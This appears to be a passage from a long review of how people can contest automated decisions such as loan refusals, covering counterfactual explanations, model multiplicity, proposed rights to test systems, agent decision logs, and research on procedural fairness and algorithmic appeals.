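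These examples assume that the person's common sense is correct, but it may not be. A 17-year-old and an 18-year-old can have nearly identical finances, but a bank has good reason to lend only to the one who can legally sign the contract.

Comparable cases may also fail to show that a decision is wrong. If the loan applicant finds that the bank approved someone almost identical to her, she has shown that the bank is inconsistent, but its mistake may have been approving the other person.

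A complaint about discrimination is different because it concerns what the model did, not whether the applicant would have repaid. Huang and Grote argue that a statement that a rejected candidate would have got an interview had he been white can by itself be grounds to demand a review. The same statement can therefore be strong evidence of discrimination but weak evidence that the decision was inaccurate. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside.

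Sometimes the statement needs support even in a discrimination case. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs after a personality test. To build his case, Behm needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his bipolar disorder had lowered the result and did not affect his work. He had past job reports to support the last point, but another candidate with the same explanation might have no such evidence.

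### Explanations chosen by an opponent

In a dispute, the organisation that wrote the refusal usually also chooses the explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish this situation from cooperative ones, such as engineers debugging their own model. A bank that expects a challenge can choose from many explanations and has no incentive to pick one that helps the challenger.

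Researchers found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual in the German Credit data. All of them can be true at once. One might mention savings, another the length of the loan and a third the applicant's age. Explanations also depend on the type of model. When the researchers generated counterfactual explanations for one type, fewer than half also held for another type that had reached the same decision. On a medical data set, two models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, but a widely used method of ranking factors could give quite different explanations for a patient even when both models made the same prediction.

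The bank can therefore truthfully tell a refused applicant that a shorter loan would have changed the result and leave out that a different age would have too. The Court of Justice suggested that a statement about how different data would have changed the result might satisfy the GDPR, and a statement about either the loan or the applicant's age would fit that description.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, name this practice and argue that explanations should aim at understanding instead of feasible advice. Huang and Grote doubt that such explanations would be enough to challenge a decision. Suppose a bank refused an applicant mainly because of his low income, but would have approved him with the same income if he had been of another race. The explanation that gives him the best understanding of the decision would mention his income, but to challenge the refusal he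 needs to know that his race made a difference.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, similarly conclude that partial disclosure leaves people dependent on the decision-maker. They add that a company that sincerely wants to pick the most helpful facts has to learn more about each person's life, which reduces that person's privacy.

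Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner could check whether the explanation is fair only by submitting inputs to the system and seeing the results, which would make the explanation redundant because the examiner could test the decisions directly. They do not claim that such testing can settle every legal question. But if the explanation is only as trustworthy as the tests that check it, the test results are more useful to the applicant.

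### Evidence about the applicant's own case

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify overturning a decision by the decision-maker's own standards. The loan applicant's figures below are invented.

**A wrong entry.** The bank's file still lists the debt that she paid off two years ago. When the bank removes the debt and runs the model again, her score rises from 0.42 to 0.64, above the threshold of 0.60. This is the strongest evidence of the three, because the bank can reject it only by doubting its own model. However, the new score shows that the refusal was wrong only if the model is right about people with her true details.

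To show that a decision wrongly counted a debt she has repaid, an applicant needs her own input data, a document showing the repayment, and either a way to test the system or a reviewer willing to rerun it. A counterfactual explanation, which states what change would have led to a different decision, is a poor substitute for seeing the data. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, a mortgage applicant whose bank has recorded her debt-to-income ratio wrongly. If the bank tells her that it would have approved her with a ratio below a certain figure, she can calculate that hers is already lower and spot the error. But the bank may well mention a different factor, so showing her the record is simpler and more reliable.

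**Facts that the model leaves out.** The applicant has just signed a permanent employment contract, which the bank's model does not record. Suppose that 42 of 100 applicants with files like hers would repay. The bank refuses all 100, so it is wrong about 42. Suppose also that 40 of the 100 have permanent contracts, and that 32 of those 40 would repay, compared with 10 of the other 60. If the bank took contracts into account, it would approve the 40 and refuse the 60. It would then wrongly approve 8 people and wrongly refuse 10, making 18 errors instead of 42.

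Freiesleben and colleagues offer a general proof that extra evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the bank estimates the chances perfectly. The proof works only for a threshold of 0.50. Suppose a bank with a threshold of 0.60 approves 100 people who each have a 0.62 chance of repaying, and is wrong about 38 of them. New evidence then splits them into 50 people with a chance of 0.59 and 50 with a chance of 0.65. The bank refuses the lower group and is now wrong about 47. The expected cost of the mistakes still cannot rise if bad loans count for more than missed good ones by the ratio the threshold implies. Extra evidence can therefore improve a strict lender's decisions by the lender's own standard while increasing the number of mistakes.

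The applicant needs little information to use this kind of evidence, mainly a list of the factors the model considers, so that she can see what is missing. The difficult part is then persuading a human reviewer that her employment contract matters enough, because the bank has no model that includes such contracts.

Developers make many choices that the data don't settle, such as the random seed used to start training. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) concludes that some patients' results in medical diagnosis depend on the random seed.

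Suppose the bank trains ten models by the same process, all about equally accurate, and four of them approve the applicant. If her true chance of repaying is above 0.60, the six that reject her are wrong. If it is 0.60 or less, the four that approve her are wrong. Either way, at least four of the ten are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove more generally that the probability that a model drawn at random from such a process is wrong about a person is at least as large as the share of models that give the less common decision.

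The split shows that the bank's method could not settle her case, not that it settled it wrongly. The 40 per cent figure is not the chance that her refusal was a mistake, because it describes a model drawn at random before anyone sees its answer, and she already knows that the bank's model refused her. If the refusal was right, all six models that refused her are correct. The bank could even take a majority vote of the ten models and refuse her again. The split seems a good reason for a careful human review, which is Huang and Grote's lower standard of evidence, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision.

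Her score of 0.42 is far below the threshold, so the four models that approve her must differ from the bank's by more than 0.18. They have evidently learned something quite different about people like her. This gives her a better complaint than she would have if all ten scores fell between 0.58 and 0.62, because she would then be a borderline case, and every threshold produces some of those.

Agreement among the ten models does not prove that the refusal is right. If they all learned from records with few irregular earners, they may all refuse her for the same bad reason. A sample of ten also tends to understate disagreement. If models were evenly split overall, the smaller share in samples of ten would average about 0.38 instead of 0.50.

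It is unclear how often such splits occur. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that the number of good models matters less than how far their predictions overlap, and that the problem may be much milder than worst-case analysis suggests. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that most research measures disagreement between models without testing whether it changes the result when a person makes the final decision.

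The applicant could discover the split herself only with the most detailed information on the scale, including the training data and the records of how the bank built the model. But the bank could report the split to her as one number. Freiesleben and colleagues want decision-makers to do this with models sampled at random and without regard to the person's details, because a bank that chose the ten models itself could choose ten that agree. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes similar measures for individual cases, but would have developers give them to the organisations that use the system, not to the people being assessed.

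| Finding (invented figures) | What it supports | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the old debt lifts 0.42 to 0.64 | Reversal, if the model is otherwise sound | Her own input data, plus the ability to test or a reviewer who reruns the model |
| People with her type of contract usually repay | Reversal, if a reviewer accepts the evidence | Reasons that list the factors considered |
| Four of ten equally accurate models approve her | A human review | The model and its records, or one figure from the bank |
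| Changing only her neighbourhood lifts 0.42 to 0.61 | A complaint that the bank used her address unfairly | The ability to test the system |
| The bank approved someone almost identical | A complaint of inconsistency | Comparable cases |

She doesn't know in advance which of these findings exists, so she can't know which information to ask for. In *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) address this by proposing that a challenge be treated as a formal dialogue. The bank starts by claiming, without giving a reason, that it should reject the loan. She can deny this without giving a reason either, and the bank must then give a ground, such as her debts. If she disputes that, the bank has to point to the record, and she can answer with proof of repayment. Whichever side runs out of sufficiently strong arguments loses. The information comes out step by step,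 so nobody has to decide at the start how much is enough. This method works best for disputes about facts and rules. If the bank answers "the model scored you at 0.42", she can dispute that ground only if she can test the model.

### A right to test the system

Stewart describes in detail how counterfactual testing might work, drawing partly on a count of lawsuits in which people with access to evidence nearly always did better. After an adverse decision in which an algorithm played a material part, the person would have 30 days to request access to a sandbox, a copy of the system that makes no real decisions. She could submit up to 50 altered versions of her application and see the score, confidence interval and percentile rank among applicants for each, but not the model's internal workings.

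The organisation would have to provide the version of the model that made the decision. If it had not kept that version, the law would presume in the person's favour. Without these rules, an organisation could update its model, show the person a result without the error and leave the original refusal in place.

Any one of four results would give her grounds for appeal:

1. A change moves the result from refusal to approval, or the reverse.
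2. A change moves her rank by more than 15 percentile points.
3. She is within 10 percentile points of the cut-off, and a change moves her rank by more than 5.
4. At least three changes have effects that fit a known pattern of discrimination, for instance when terms associated with older people repeatedly lower the score.

In Stewart's example, a hiring system rejects Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, with a score of 0.42 against a threshold of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, changing her name raises it to 0.58, and replacing "J2EE, SOAP" with the names of newer software tools raises it to 0.69. The employer then has to justify these differences to an independent adjudicator. Maria wins if the employer can say only that it trained the model on historical data and doesn't know why the scores differ.

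The employer might better answer that the altered application may describe a person who can't exist, since someone who graduated in 2011 would not normally have the 25 years of experience on Maria's CV. A model can behave strangely on such inputs. Knowledge of newer tools may also be relevant to the job. Stewart accepts that the dispute is often about whether two versions of an application are equivalent, and would let the adjudicator decide. Regulators would list changes that should not matter, such as the format of an address.

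Stewart acknowledges that these numbers are provisional. The 15-point limit should exceed the random variation in scores, which was 2 to 5 percentile points for equivalent inputs in informal tests. A limit of 10 points would flag about 40 per cent of changes, and a limit of 20 about 8 per cent. But the 5-point limit for borderline applicants is at the top of the range of random variation, so some of them would have grounds for appeal by chance.

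With fifty queries, the loan applicant can test the corrected debt once, test her neighbourhood a few times, and repeat any surprising result. Fifty may be too few when characteristics affect the decision in combination. Huang and Grote observe that changing a woman's race or her sex separately might make no difference to a hiring decision, while changing both would. Six yes-or-no characteristics can be changed in 63 different combinations, which is more than she could test. She may also fail to think of the right test. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with a headache who knows every fact about her own life but not which one matters, so they want case workers to help.

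### Will people or companies game it?

The main objection to testing is that applicants will learn how to get approved without becoming better borrowers. Stewart replies that 50 queries explore less than 1 per cent of the possible inputs to a typical system, so nobody could reconstruct it. Organisations could also look for groups of people who pool their queries, and limit repeated testing. One suggested limit is ten queries a month across all of a person's applications, which is hard to reconcile with allowing 50 for a single decision. Stewart cites fair housing testing in the United States as a precedent. Since 1968, testers there have posed as matched pairs of home-seekers who differ only in a characteristic such as race, and this has not led to widespread gaming.

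Housing testing is a weaker precedent than it looks, because testers learn whether a landlord discriminates, not which answers would get them a flat. An applicant also doesn't need to reconstruct the model, since one change that works is enough. By halving a £100,000 range each time, she can find an income cut-off to the nearest £1,000 in about seven queries, so she could find the cut-offs for seven separate factors within her allowance.

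This does less harm if the bank checks what applicants tell it. Knowing the income cut-off doesn't help someone who has to produce payslips. Knowing how the model treats job descriptions might help an applicant who can describe the same job in several ways, but if rewording is enough to get a loan, the model has a fault that the bank should want to find. The objection is stronger for fraud detection, where the person testing the system may be a fraudster. Stewart would let only licensed representatives test such systems, or delay access until the results are no longer useful for evasion.

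Huang and Grote raise two further problems. Repeated queries can reveal private information about the people in the training data, which is another reason to limit such queries. And people who already have advantages may be better at exploiting what they learn, so testing could widen existing inequalities.

Companies could also cheat. A system that recognises a test could ignore names and ages in the sandbox while still using them for real applicants, much as some cars detected emissions tests. Stewart proposes surprise audits with unusual changes, logs that show whether tests and real applications go through the same process, and penalties for treating them differently. An applicant could not detect this cheating herself, because a rigged sandbox would still give her original application its score of 0.42. She can therefore rely on her right to test only if a regulator tests the sandbox.

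### When an agent makes the decision

The formal account assumes that the same application always gets the same score. But an AI agent that searches for records, reads documents, calls a scoring tool and then writes a decision can take different steps each time. The applicant then faces a probability of refusal rather than a score above or below a threshold.

Suppose that an agent refuses her application in 60 per cent of runs and approves it in the other 40. By the same reasoning as with the ten models, the agent is wrong in at least 40 per cent of runs, whichever answer is right. Here, though, the disagreement is within the system that the bank uses, so she only needs someone to run the agent again and does not need the bank to train other models.

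Ten runs would almost certainly reveal the problem. If the runs are independent, an agent that refuses her 60 per cent of the time has about a 0.6 per cent chance (0.6¹⁰) of refusing her all ten times. Ten refusals would therefore be good evidence that the true rate is higher than 60 per cent. They would not show that it is 100 per cent, because an agent that refuses her 95 times in 100 would produce ten straight refusals about 60 per cent of the time. Nor would they show that the refusal is right, since the agent could misread the same document on every run.

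Random variation also undermines simple counterfactual testing. The agent that refuses her application 60 per cent of the time would approve the identical application 40 per cent of the time. If she changed her neighbourhood between two attempts and the second was approved, she might wrongly conclude that the neighbourhood mattered, and she would satisfy Stewart's first test by chance. She has to run each version many times and compare the rates, so a limit of 50 queries is tight for an agent, though generous for a scoring model. Even if she spent all 50 on one question, with 25 runs for each version, a fall in the refusal rate from 60 to 30 per cent would be only a little over twice the difference that chance typically produces.

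The decision-maker can exploit the same variation. If 60 per cent of runs end in refusal, five runs in a row will all do so about 8 per cent of the time. A company that repeated the five-run test a dozen times without disclosing it would have a better than even chance of getting at least one set of five refusals to show a reviewer. Whoever carries out the runs should fix their number beforehand and report all of them.

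A complete log records which documents the agent found, which tools it used and what they returned. If the agent had found a court judgment against another person with the applicant's name, the judgment would appear in the log, and she could correct the error like any other wrong entry. When a decision involves an agent, the log is therefore part of the applicant's input data. Without the log she might never learn that the judgment had played a part, because she didn't supply it and it may not appear in the refusal letter.

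The log also lets a reviewer test whether the agent decides consistently. If the agent is simply run again, it repeats its search for records and may find different ones, so an approval might mean only that a credit agency has updated its file. To measure the agent's own inconsistency, the reviewer has to give the stored documents to the same version of the agent. This is impossible if the bank kept the refusal letter but not the documents, which is a good reason to extend Stewart's presumption about missing versions to missing documents.

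Logs may also contain the reasoning that the agent wrote before deciding, but this reasoning is itself an output of the model and may not give the real cause of the decision. An agent can write that it refused her because of a short employment history when the court judgment made the difference, even if nobody chose to mislead her. The written reasoning still gives her something to investigate, and she can test it like any other claim. If employment history was the cause, replaying the case with a longer history should sharply reduce the refusals. If the refusal rate stays at about 60 per cent and falls only when the reviewer removes the judgment, the stated reason was wrong.

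## Psychology experiments on fairness under unequal information

A refused applicant has to decide whether to object before she has any evidence of this kind, when she may have little to go on except how the bank has treated her. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have studied how people in that position judge decisions. Their best-known finding, the fair process effect, is that people accept a bad outcome more readily when they judge the procedure fair.

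### Control over the process

The research began at the University of North Carolina, where the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran simulated disputes under two kinds of trial. In an adversarial trial, the kind used in England and the United States, each side finds and presents its own evidence while the judge mostly listens. In an inquisitorial trial, closer to the practice of much of continental Europe, the court directs the investigation. Peluso Lopes recounts that participants thought the adversarial results fairer, whichever way the case went. American habit doesn't seem to explain this, because Lind, Erickson and colleagues found a similar preference in Britain, France and West Germany in 1978.

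Thibaut and Walker explained the preference by separating two kinds of control. Process control is power over the evidence and arguments that reach the person who decides, and decision control is power over the decision. The judge has decision control in both kinds of trial, so the difference lies in process control. On this account, people will let a stranger decide their case if they control the evidence and arguments the stranger hears. A loan applicant never had decision control. An appeal can give her process control, but she gets little of it if the bank decides which documents count.

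*A Theory of Procedure* (1978) limits the argument to conflicts of interest. For disputes purely about what is true, such as scientific ones, it favors a neutral investigator who controls both the evidence and the decision. A disputed loan involves both kinds of conflict. Whether the applicant has repaid her old debt is a question of fact, but she and the bank want different answers.

### Who digs for evidence

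Lawyers often claim that partisan advocates find more of the relevant facts than neutral investigators would. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) tested this claim in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, with 104 first-year law students acting as lawyers in an invented criminal case. In the case, Adams had stabbed his friend Zemp with a piece of glass in a tavern after Zemp knocked him to the floor and threw something at him. The only question was whether this was justified self-defence.

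The students bought facts about the case from the experimenter in five rounds. They paid in points that they believed would affect their earnings, and each new fact cost more than the last. Eight other law students had rated beforehand how far each fact favoured one man or the other. After the final round, each student chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

Half of the students worked for a client and expected more money if he won, while the others had to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision and earned the same whatever the decision was. The researchers also led each student to believe that the opposing lawyer was either partisan or neutral, and they controlled whether 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts a student bought favoured his side.

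When at least half of the facts were favourable, partisan lawyers searched no harder than neutral ones. When only a quarter were favourable, partisan lawyers bought about 26 facts on average and neutral lawyers about 20. Partisan lawyers then passed on almost nothing that hurt their client, whereas neutral lawyers passed on nearly the same mix of favourable and unfavourable facts they had found.

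The researchers paired the students to see what evidence a judge would receive from both sides. The table gives the approximate share of that evidence favouring one party, A.

| The two lawyers | 50% of the facts found favour A | 25% favour A | 75% favour A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both neutral | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| Partisan for A, neutral opponent | 60% | 33% | 88% |
| Both partisan | 50% | 36% | 64% |

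When two partisans faced each other, the evidence shifted towards the side that had started with worse facts, almost entirely because that side searched harder. The partisan with weak evidence bought 27.5 facts on average, and about 7 of them helped his client. His opponent, who had less need to search, bought 17, and about 13 of them helped. If each passes on only what helps his client, the weaker side supplies 7 facts out of 20, or 35 per cent.

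The weaker lawyer could catch up because he had the same training as his opponent and bought from the same pool of facts at the same prices. A loan applicant has none of these advantages. If the weaker lawyer could have afforded only eight facts, two of them helpful, his share would have dropped to about 13 per cent, well below the 25 per cent that two neutral lawyers would have reported. On these figures, an adversarial contest protects the weaker party only if she can search about as freely as her opponent, and otherwise a neutral investigator serves her better.

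The middle row of the table resembles a bank's internal review in which staff argue for the refusal and the reviewer only tries to be neutral. The bank is then party A, which gained 8 to 13 percentage points in the experiment whatever the facts were. An applicant with a good advocate in front of a neutral ombudsman would gain in the same way.

None of this makes adversarial hearings more accurate. Every arrangement gave the judge about the same number of distinct facts, 18 to 20. As Lind and colleagues point out, the extra searching corrects for bad luck in what the lawyers find first, but if three quarters of all the evidence really is against someone, the judge sees a case that looks more favorable to that person than it is. The experiment is also limited because it used one stabbing case, with eight to ten students in each condition, and some of the opponents were imaginary. The researchers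 measured what reached the judge, not what a judge would have decided.

The students also rated how fairly the opposing lawyer had behaved. Partisans rated a partisan opponent as less fair than a neutral one when the facts were against them, but not when the facts were balanced or favourable. Their ratings depended partly on whether they were losing, which is a reason for caution with every fairness rating in this literature.

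### A say that changes nothing

Thibaut and Walker assumed that people want process control because it helps them get a fair result. If so, a chance to speak after the decision is final should be worth nothing to them. Kaplow likewise assumes that people place no value on hearings that cannot change the result.

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley gave 179 students a task and a performance goal set by the experimenter. Some students could give their opinion before the goal was fixed, others only afterwards, when it could no longer make a difference, and the rest not at all. Students who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest, so influence mattered, but those who spoke too late still judged it fairer than those who never spoke. Feeling in control explained some, but not all, of the benefit of voice.

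The usual explanation is that people learn from procedures where they stand with an authority. Peluso Lopes lists four things that people look for, according to the psychologist Tom Tyler. They want voice, the chance to state their case. They also want to feel that the authority means well by them, treats them as full members of society, and is neutral, meaning that it is honest and consistent and bases its decisions on facts.

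A bank can satisfy most of this list without disclosing anything about its model. It can invite the applicant to write in, thank her and answer politely. Neutrality requires treating applicants consistently, but she can't see how the bank treats the others, so she has to judge its neutrality from its manner too.

Some people may also overrate what having a voice can achieve. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) found that having a voice made people expect a better result even when everyone involved had one, so it could not have improved everyone's chances. This makes the 1990 result harder to interpret, since even students who spoke too late may have half hoped that someone would listen. An invitation to "tell us your side" can also raise expectations that the reviewer does not intend to meet.

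Inviting people to speak can backfire. The psychologist Robert Folger and colleagues, who named the fair process effect in 1979, also found a "frustration effect". People who had been able to speak could be less satisfied than people who hadn't, once they learned that somebody else also thought the outcome unfair. A refused applicant who learns that others also think the decision unfair may therefore come to resent the hearing that first reassured her.

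### Judging an outcome without a comparison

People often judge whether they have received a fair share by looking at what others received. Equity theory, an influential account from the 1960s, expresses this as a comparison of ratios. If O is what a person gets out of an exchange and I is what she puts in, she thinks the result fair when

O(self) / I(self) = O(other) / I(other).

*How do I judge my outcome* (van den Bos, Lind and colleagues, 1997) argues that people who don't know what others received can't judge their own outcome by comparison, so they use the fairness of the procedure as a substitute.

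In one experiment, participants worked on a task and then all received the same number of lottery tickets. The researchers let some of them say beforehand how many tickets they thought they should get. After handing out the tickets, the researchers told some participants that another person had received more, fewer or the same number, and told others nothing. Among those told nothing, participants who had given their opinion were clearly happier with their tickets and thought them fairer. The procedure mattered much less to participants who knew what the other person had received, because they could judge their tickets directly.

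Van den Bos, Wilke and Lind then tested trust in the same way in *When Do We Need Procedural Fairness?* (1998). Participants learned that the authority deciding their outcome was trustworthy, learned that it was untrustworthy, or learned nothing about it. Voice again had its strongest effect on how participants felt about their outcome when they had learned nothing about the authority. It had much less effect when they knew the authority was trustworthy or, more surprisingly, untrustworthy.

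In a later chapter, van den Bos explains in *Trust in Social Institutions* why this happens so often outside the laboratory. A person who depends on an authority wants to know whether it will exploit or exclude her, but she usually lacks the long experience needed to find out for certain. A few encounters are enough to form an impression of whether the people she deals with are fair, so she uses the behaviour of a civil servant, judge or clerk as a proxy for the reliability of the whole institution. Van den Bos adds that few people can read court rulings, so much of what they think of the law also rests on proxies.

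He distinguishes this shortage of information from personal uncertainty, which is doubt about oneself and one's place in the world. Most people find such doubt unpleasant, and it can make them quick to distrust anyone with power over them. A loan refusal may well cause both, since the applicant doesn't know why the bank refused her and may start to wonder whether she is as reliable as she thought.

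Van Dijke, de Cremer and Mayer (2010) found in a field study and a laboratory experiment that fair procedures influence people more when the authority has more power over them, and that this influence works through trust. Together with the studies by van den Bos and his colleagues, this suggests that a process that seems fair will matter most to people who know little about a powerful organisation. Nearly everyone who faces an automated refusal is in that position.

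Participants in these experiments lacked information about what other people received, or about whether the authority deserved trust, rather than the reason for the decision. On the scale of information an applicant might hold, this is closest to comparable cases. If she could see how the bank treated similar applicants, a polite letter should influence her less. An organisation therefore loses little by showing a good record, but does better to stay vague and be polite if its record is bad.

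Timing may weaken the effect for automated decisions. In another pair of experiments from 1997, van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke found that people rely more on whatever they learn first, so a procedure shapes their judgement more if they learn about it before the outcome. Someone who is refused a loan online usually gets the answer within seconds and learns about the procedure later, if she asks.

Prior trust also changes how people respond to the combination of procedure and outcome. Some researchers had found that people react especially badly when both are unfair, and others that people react especially well when both are fair. Over three studies, Bianchi, Brockner and colleagues found the first pattern among people who trusted the authority and the second among people who did not. People reacted most when the authority surprised them. A claimant who already distrusts a benefits agency may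 therefore give it little credit for a polite hearing that ends in refusal, because she would be surprised only if both the hearing and the result were fair.

### Earned trust or easy acceptance

One can see the fair process effect as good news. If fair treatment usually accompanies good decisions, then someone who relies on it when she has nothing better to go on is reasoning sensibly, and the organisation that treats her well has earned her trust.

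How much a complainant can infer from fair treatment depends on how easily an untrustworthy organisation can imitate it. Suppose that half of all organisations are trustworthy, and that 90 per cent of the trustworthy ones treat complainants fairly, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Out of 100 organisations, 45 trustworthy and 15 untrustworthy ones will then treat a complainant fairly, so fair treatment raises the chance that she is dealing with a trustworthy one from 50 to 75 per cent. Now suppose the untrustworthy organisations learn that politeness reduces complaints, and 80 per cent of them adopt it without changing anything else. Treatment that seems fair then raises the chance only to 53 per cent, so she learns almost nothing from it. A polite letter costs an organisation much less than an honest review, and software has reduced the cost of the letter further.

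The psychologist Robert MacCoun made the sceptical case in *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005), which describes procedural fairness as a double-edged sword. He accepted that the effect is real and turns up nearly everywhere researchers look. This worried him because an authority that knows about the effect can use a pleasant procedure to win acceptance for decisions that harm the people who accept them.

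The two sides of this argument can mean different things by "legitimate". Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an authority is entitled to decide and their feeling that they should go along with it. Actual legitimacy is whether the authority is entitled to decide, which for Solum depends on whether the person could really take part. Suppose the bank's reviewer listens to the applicant for half an hour, thanks her warmly and never opens the file that still lists her old debt. She may leave satisfied, and the review would have perceived legitimacy without the actual kind. If a thorough reviewer corrected the file but sent her a curt and baffling letter, the review would have actual legitimacy without the perceived kind. The experiments measure perceived legitimacy or something near it, such as satisfaction, so their ratings cannot show which review was actually legitimate.

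The experiments also don't prove MacCoun's fear correct. There was no right number of lottery tickets, so the contented participants were not accepting a mistake. The studies show that people rely on the procedure when they can't compare their outcome with others', not that a fair procedure would make them accept a clear error they could have corrected. A direct test would give people decisions that the researchers know to be wrong, vary both the courtesy of the procedure and the evidence people can see, and count who objects. The existing results weakly suggest that courtesy would suppress the most objections where people have the least evidence.

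A fair procedure can also change whom people blame. Van den Bos, Bruins and colleagues found in 1999 that the fair process effect can reverse when an unfair procedure gives people an excuse for a bad result. People who fail a test can blame the test if it was unfair, but have to look for the cause in themselves if it was fair. Ansems, van den Bos and Mak asked 239 people in the Netherlands to imagine being the defendant at a fair or unfair criminal hearing. They found the ordinary fair process effect, with signs that a tendency to blame outside causes may alter it. After a courteous review, an applicant whom a bank wrongly refused may blame herself and stop looking for the bank's mistake.

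### Outside the laboratory

The field study *Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution* (Lind, Kulik and colleagues, 1993) examined whether people take a dispute further. It followed American lawsuits that courts had sent to an arbitrator, whose award either side could reject in favour of a trial. Both individuals and companies were more likely to accept the award if they thought the hearing was fair. Nobody assigned the hearings at random, so some of the hearings that seemed fairer may really have produced better awards. But the study does show the effect where real money was at stake and a further appeal was open.

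Most of the randomised trials come from policing. In the Queensland Community Engagement Trial, which Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues reported in 2013, police ran 60 roadside operations to test drivers' breath for alcohol. At 30 of these, chosen at random, officers followed a script that explained the tests to drivers, asked for their views and thanked them. Drivers who heard the script reported fairer treatment and thought better of the police, though only about one in eight returned the questionnaire.

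MacQueen and Bradford (2015) tried a similar approach with road police in Scotland, and drivers in the areas that adopted it reported less trust in the police and less satisfaction than drivers elsewhere. The researchers later attributed much of this to how the force had introduced the change to its own officers. So a script that works in one organisation can fail in another, and a bank can't assume that customers will like a friendly paragraph added to its refusal letters.

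Survey evidence is more plentiful but reveals less about causes. Walters and Bolger (2019) combined dozens of studies and found that people who think authorities treat them fairly also tend to regard them as legitimate, and that those who do tend to obey the law. Nagin and Telep (2017) objected that such correlations don't show that fairer treatment causes obedience. People who already respect the law may remember their encounters with officials more favorably, or behave in ways that lead officials to treat them better.

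A trial by Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) covered 120 high-crime areas in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers gave randomly chosen officers five days of training in procedural justice and sent observers to watch them at work. The trained officers treated people more fairly and made far fewer arrests than the untrained officers. Recorded crime in their areas fell by 14 per cent relative to the comparison areas, and residents there were less likely to think that the police harassed people or used unnecessary force.

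Officers treated people better, but those residents did not rate the police as significantly more legitimate or procedurally fair, perhaps because most residents never met one of the trained officers. An organisation that judged its complaints process only by people's ratings could therefore miss a real improvement, or mistake politeness for one.

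## Experiments on how people judge and appeal automated decisions

The authorities in those experiments were human judges, supervisors and police officers. From about 2018, researchers in human-computer interaction studied similar questions about software, usually by describing an automated decision to people online and asking how fair it seemed.

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, invented people whom a computer had turned down for a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, moved off an overbooked flight, or locked out of a bank account. They wrote four styles of explanation:

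- **input influence:** how much each detail counted for or against the person;
- **sensitivity:** how far each detail would have to change to alter the result, which is a counterfactual explanation;
- **case-based:** the most similar past customer, and how that customer turned out;
- **demographic:** how often people of the same age, sex or occupation got each result.

Nineteen people talked through 15 cases each in a laboratory. Another 325 people read 12 cases each online, and each person saw either one style of explanation or none. Another 65 people read about one applicant whom four lenders or insurers had refused, each explaining its refusal in a different style. Participants rated statements such as "The decision-making process was fair" on a five-point scale.

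People who saw only one style of explanation gave similar ratings whichever style it was, except on two measures. Style mattered more to people who could compare all four. They rated the case-based explanation as less fair than the others, most consistently when they compared it with the sensitivity explanation. In the laboratory, one participant praised a sensitivity explanation because it told the rejected borrower what he could do differently. The same participant objected to a case-based explanation because a past employee's poor performance might have had causes that did not apply to the new candidate.

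People therefore gave their highest ratings to advice and their lowest to the style that gave them something definite to dispute. A bank that chose its explanations by these fairness ratings might prefer advice to evidence, although one past customer is weak evidence. A real applicant usually receives one letter, so the people who saw only one style are probably a better guide to her reaction. Their responses suggest that the style would hardly change it. Binns and colleagues did not test whether the style would help her find a mistake, and they wrote the explanations themselves instead of taking them from a working model.

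### The effect of a good result

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, came closer to a real decision. They told workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, that the site was trying out an algorithm for awarding its "Master" qualification, which gives access to better-paid work. Workers submitted an ID and were told whether they had passed. The results were random, as the researchers explained at the end, and the analysis covered 579 responses.

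Workers who failed rated the algorithm 1.04 points lower on a seven-point fairness scale than workers who passed. Telling some workers that the algorithm's error rate was 10.7 per cent for women and 2.6 per cent for men lowered their ratings by only 0.41 points.

Workers who failed may have had a good reason for their low ratings, since someone who expects to pass and fails has some evidence that the algorithm is wrong. But the gap also appeared among workers who had predicted that they would fail. In this group, those who passed rated the algorithm as fairer than those who failed, even though it had contradicted their own judgement.

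Half of the workers read that the organisation published the algorithm's features, how it was optimised and its accuracy, while the other half read that it published nothing. Openness had no overall effect on the ratings, but it made the penalty for a biased algorithm about half a point larger. Disclosure should arguably work this way, since people ought to think worse of a system once they can see that it is biased. However, the workers read only that the information existed and could not look at it, so the experiment tested a reputation for openness more than information itself.

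### Does a right to appeal help?

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on social media moderation that compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. No form of appeal made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made people feel more in control. The appeals that participants wrote suggest one reason. People contested the decision itself, but also the purpose of moderating posts, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. A reviewer who can only restore a post cannot address most of these objections.

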